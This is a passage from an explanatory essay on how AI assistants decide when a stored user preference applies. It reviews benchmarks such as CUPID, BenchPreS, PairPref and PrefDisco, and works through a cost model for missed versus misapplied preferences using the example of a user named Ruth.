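In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same failure in ordinary chat. They invented 100 users, each with ten preferences that came up in conversation and three more that an attentive listener could deduce. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics might also want natural cleaning products. All seven models they tested did worse on the deduced preferences than on those that came up in conversation.

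Adding one sentence that reminded the models to consider the user's past preferences helped a great deal. With the reminder, five of the seven models did better on deduced preferences than they had on the original ones without it. Those five could evidently make the inference but didn't do so unprompted. The two GPT-5 models also improved, but by less. However, a model told to look for preferences everywhere may use them where they don't apply.

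Preferences from different domains can also conflict. Ruth might be fascinated by glaciers and find big groups tiring, while most glacier tours take 30 people. A good plan would respect both preferences, perhaps with a private guide or a quiet weekday departure.

### Preferences that hold in only one context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell which context a preference belongs to. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasize classical methods in papers with Dr Chen, who had objected to newer ones, and computational methods in papers with Dr Park, who had argued for them. The researcher then asks for help with another paper and names the co-author, and the model has to work out what the researcher wants.

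CUPID contains 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations. Kim and colleagues measured precision, the share of the model's inferred expectations that were right for the new request, and recall, the share of the user's real expectations that the model found. None of the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, exceeded 50 percent precision or 65 percent recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 49.1 percent precision and 64.6 percent recall.

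Eight of the ten models did worse on histories that included an opposite preference from another context than on simpler histories. Kim and colleagues also examined 50 poor answers from DeepSeek-R1 and found that 86 percent used a preference from the wrong context instead of the one that applied.

Finding the right conversations was the main difficulty. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received only the conversations that shared the relevant preference, its precision rose to 69.6 percent and its recall to 84.5 percent. Writing a suitable reply was easier. DeepSeek-R1's replies scored 7.68 out of 10 when it had to infer the preference and 9.66 when given it directly.

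The users are again synthetic. A language model invented their preferences and wrote both sides of the conversations. Human annotators checked that the preferences were visible in the users' messages. As with the document-specific preferences in PRELUDE, the researchers decided in advance where each preference applied, so the results don't show how often real people's preferences apply only in some situations.

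### A joking letter to the tax office

Some preferences that are fine in a chat with an assistant are harmful in a letter it writes for the user. For *BenchPreS* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues created ten synthetic users whose stored memories each included five preferences about the assistant's replies, covering its role, format, tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname. Models then wrote on the user's behalf to 39 kinds of recipient, including a tax official who had to resolve a discrepancy. In that letter, a model might reasonably follow a preference for bold text but not one for jokes.

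Three of the researchers judged which preferences suited which letters, and the benchmark kept only cases on which all three agreed. On average, fewer than two of the five preferences were suitable. The next table shows how often four models applied suitable and unsuitable preferences, first with ordinary instructions and then with an instruction to leave out anything inappropriate.

| Model | Suitable, ordinary | Unsuitable, ordinary | Suitable, selective | Unsuitable, selective |
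|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Another described a rental history from a comedian's point of view. All ten models in the study could list every preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause the errors.

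Yoon, Hong and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences more closely also over-apply them more. Their data support this only weakly. Across the ten models, the rates of applying suitable and unsuitable preferences correlate at about 0.49, but the correlation falls to about 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that applied few preferences of either kind. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, yet their rates for unsuitable ones differed by up to 45 points.

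The evidence within individual models is mixed. Turning on explicit reasoning raised both rates in two model families, which fits the conclusion. But the selective instruction reduced Gemini's unsuitable uses by 74 points and its suitable ones by only four. Much of the over-application seems to come from how the model interprets its instructions, and a developer can reduce it easily. It would probably be harder to reduce in less formal settings, where even people disagree about what is appropriate.

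### The same request in two situations

Some preferences clearly don't suit the setting, such as a liking for jokes when dealing with a tax office. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests less obvious cases by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the circumstances. In one pair, a user who normally accepts only single-origin coffee made by hand asks which coffee to buy at a market. The user has plenty of credit on a wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-service urn in the second. The preference should determine the answer only in the first.

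PairPref has 1,227 such pairs, covering 45 preferences. The eight models, all from 2026, first chose from four prepared replies, then wrote their own replies to the same requests. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Chose the preferred option when it fitted | Chose it when it did not fit | Written answers: preference used both times | Written answers: both appropriate |
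|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most models distinguished the two situations fairly well when they chose from a list of replies. When they wrote their own answers, all eight used the preference in both situations at least 71 percent of the time. For the user with little credit, Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it advised skipping the urn and having coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a stored preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it, while seeing a list of replies reminds them that they can set it aside.

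A stricter instruction helped less than in BenchPreS. With it, GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times in 54.0 percent of pairs, down from 71.0 percent, and gave two appropriate answers in 26.8 percent, up from 17.9 percent. When the models chose from the list, the same instruction made seven of the eight less likely to use the preference where it fit.

The figures for written answers may exaggerate the problem. Another language model graded the answers, and it counted even implicit reliance on the preference as use. The researchers also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one recommendation for someone alone and another for someone with company, though a real user might find such an answer helpful. GPT-5.5 invented the situations, and the human check covered a revised sample rather than the collection used to test the models.

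### Why sorting memories by topic is not enough

One possible remedy is to show the model only the memories that concern the subject of the request. This should reduce the most obvious errors, in which the model inappropriately uses memories from other domains. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models for these errors and found a median failure rate of 53 percent. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory*, sorted the same memories into fixed domains, which reduced the errors in six of the seven models they tested.

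But separating domains could also prevent useful transfer. If the assistant files Ruth's dislike of big groups under "work", it may not use it when planning her holiday. Sorting also wouldn't solve the coffee problem, where the memory and the request concern the same subject. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4 percent of pairs, because the information that distinguished the situations was missing. A system therefore has to take the circumstances into account before it filters the memories.

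### One boat trip, two mistakes

Ruth's email about the team outing shows that big groups tire her. She now asks her assistant, "Which fjord boat trip should I book?" One trip is on a ship with 300 passengers and the other on a boat for 12.

If she is travelling alone in June, the small boat is the better choice. An assistant whose search doesn't find the email about the outing may recommend the ship because it is popular, missing a preference it had evidence for. If she is organizing a trip for the 40 people in her department, the small boat would be useless, however much she would enjoy it. An assistant that recommended it would be misapplying a real preference.

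Making the assistant more eager to use what it knows reduces the first mistake and increases the second. Suppose it estimates a probability p that Ruth would want her dislike of groups to influence the answer. If missing the preference costs her m and misapplying it costs her c, the assistant should use the preference when

p × m > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (m + c)

If missing a preference and misapplying it are equally bad, the assistant should use the preference whenever p is above 50 percent. If misapplying it is five times as bad as missing it, the assistant should use it only when p is above 83 percent.

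Suppose Ruth makes 100 requests to which the preference might be relevant, and she would want it used in 40 of them. The table shows invented results for five rules, with the total penalty under three assumptions. The less serious mistake always carries a penalty of 1.

| Use the preference | Missed | Misapplied | Cost if equally bad | Cost if misapplying is 5 times as bad | Cost if missing is 5 times as bad |
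|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| If p is at least 90% | 21 | 1 | 22 | 26 | 106 |
| If p is at least 50% | 9 | 7 | 16 | 44 | 52 |
| If p is at least 20% | 2 | 21 | 23 | 107 | 31 |
| Always | 0 | 60 | 60 | 300 | 60 |

Each rule is best under at most one of the three assumptions. For a restaurant suggestion that Ruth can ignore, the assistant can apply stored preferences freely. For a letter to the tax office or a ticket that she can't return, it should apply them cautiously. A benchmark that only rewards the use of memory would always favour the rule in the last row. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore mixes tasks that need a stored preference with tasks in which the model should ignore the preference or limit its influence.

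If the rates from BenchPreS applied to Ruth's requests, Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary instructions would miss the preference about 5 times and misapply it about 52 times. With the selective instruction, it would miss it about 6 times and misapply it about 8 times. That would be a large improvement unless missing the preference were far worse than misapplying it. But if misapplying the preference were five times as bad as missing it, Ruth would still be slightly better off with an assistant that never used it.

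Changing the threshold makes one mistake less common but the other more common. To reduce both, the assistant has to estimate p better by learning more about Ruth or the situation, and the easiest way to do that is often to ask her.

### Asking instead of guessing

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models benefit from asking users about their preferences. They gave 21 models problems in mathematics, science, medicine and social reasoning, along with simulated users who wanted different kinds of explanation, such as plain language or more reassurance. Each model answered under three conditions: without knowing the preferences, after asking the user up to five questions, and with a full list of the preferences.

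Li, Bose and colleagues scored the answers models gave after questioning users on a scale where 0 is the generic answer and 100 is the answer based on the full list. The score is calculated in the same way as the gap closed, with complete information as the ceiling. It was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29 percent), meaning that the answers given after questioning suited users less well than generic ones.

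Most models asked too few questions, averaging about 1.5. Conversations with more questions tended to produce better-suited answers, with a correlation of 0.445. But when Li, Bose and colleagues forced the models to ask a fixed number of questions, additional questions improved results on social reasoning and worsened them on mathematics and science.

Personalizing the explanations also made the models' answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2 percent of the problems with no information about preferences, 61.8 percent with the full list of preferences and 60.1 percent after asking questions. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from the conversation. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the loss reached 12.1 percent. Li, Bose and colleagues suggest that a model trained to solve problems in one way may fail when it has to use another, for example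 when it must avoid calculus for a beginner. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lose less.

PrefDisco's users had no history with the assistant and volunteered nothing beyond direct answers to its questions. An assistant that already knows a lot about Ruth has an easier task. It needs to ask only when it is unsure whether a preference applies, and the question can be short.

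In the boat example, the assistant could use the preference when p is at least 90 percent, ignore it when p is below 20 percent, and ask in between. With the invented figures, it would ask 39 questions. If Ruth always answered correctly, it would make three mistakes, compared with 16 under the best rule without questions. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, asking is worthwhile as long as a question is less than a third as bad for her as a mistake. If each question is half as bad as a mistake, she would be better off letting the assistant guess.

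The wording of the question matters too. Lai and colleagues found that people misjudge what drives their own choices, so "How important is group size to you?" may get an unreliable answer. The answer to "Who is going with you?" is a fact Ruth knows, and it is enough to choose between the boats.

How often an assistant should ask depends on how much questions and mistakes bother real people, which these benchmarks cannot measure. The users in MPT, CUPID, BenchPreS, PairPref and PrefDisco are all synthetic, as are those of Guo and colleagues. A simulated user never gets tired of answering questions or stops using an assistant after a bad recommendation. Google could measure this with people who have turned on Personal Intelligence, by comparing how often they correct its answers, ask for a version without personalization, or disconnect their apps.

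Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that an assistant also can't ask the user when it works unattended. If Ruth's assistant is booking the boat overnight and can't tell whether she is travelling alone, it could reserve a refundable ticket or wait until morning.
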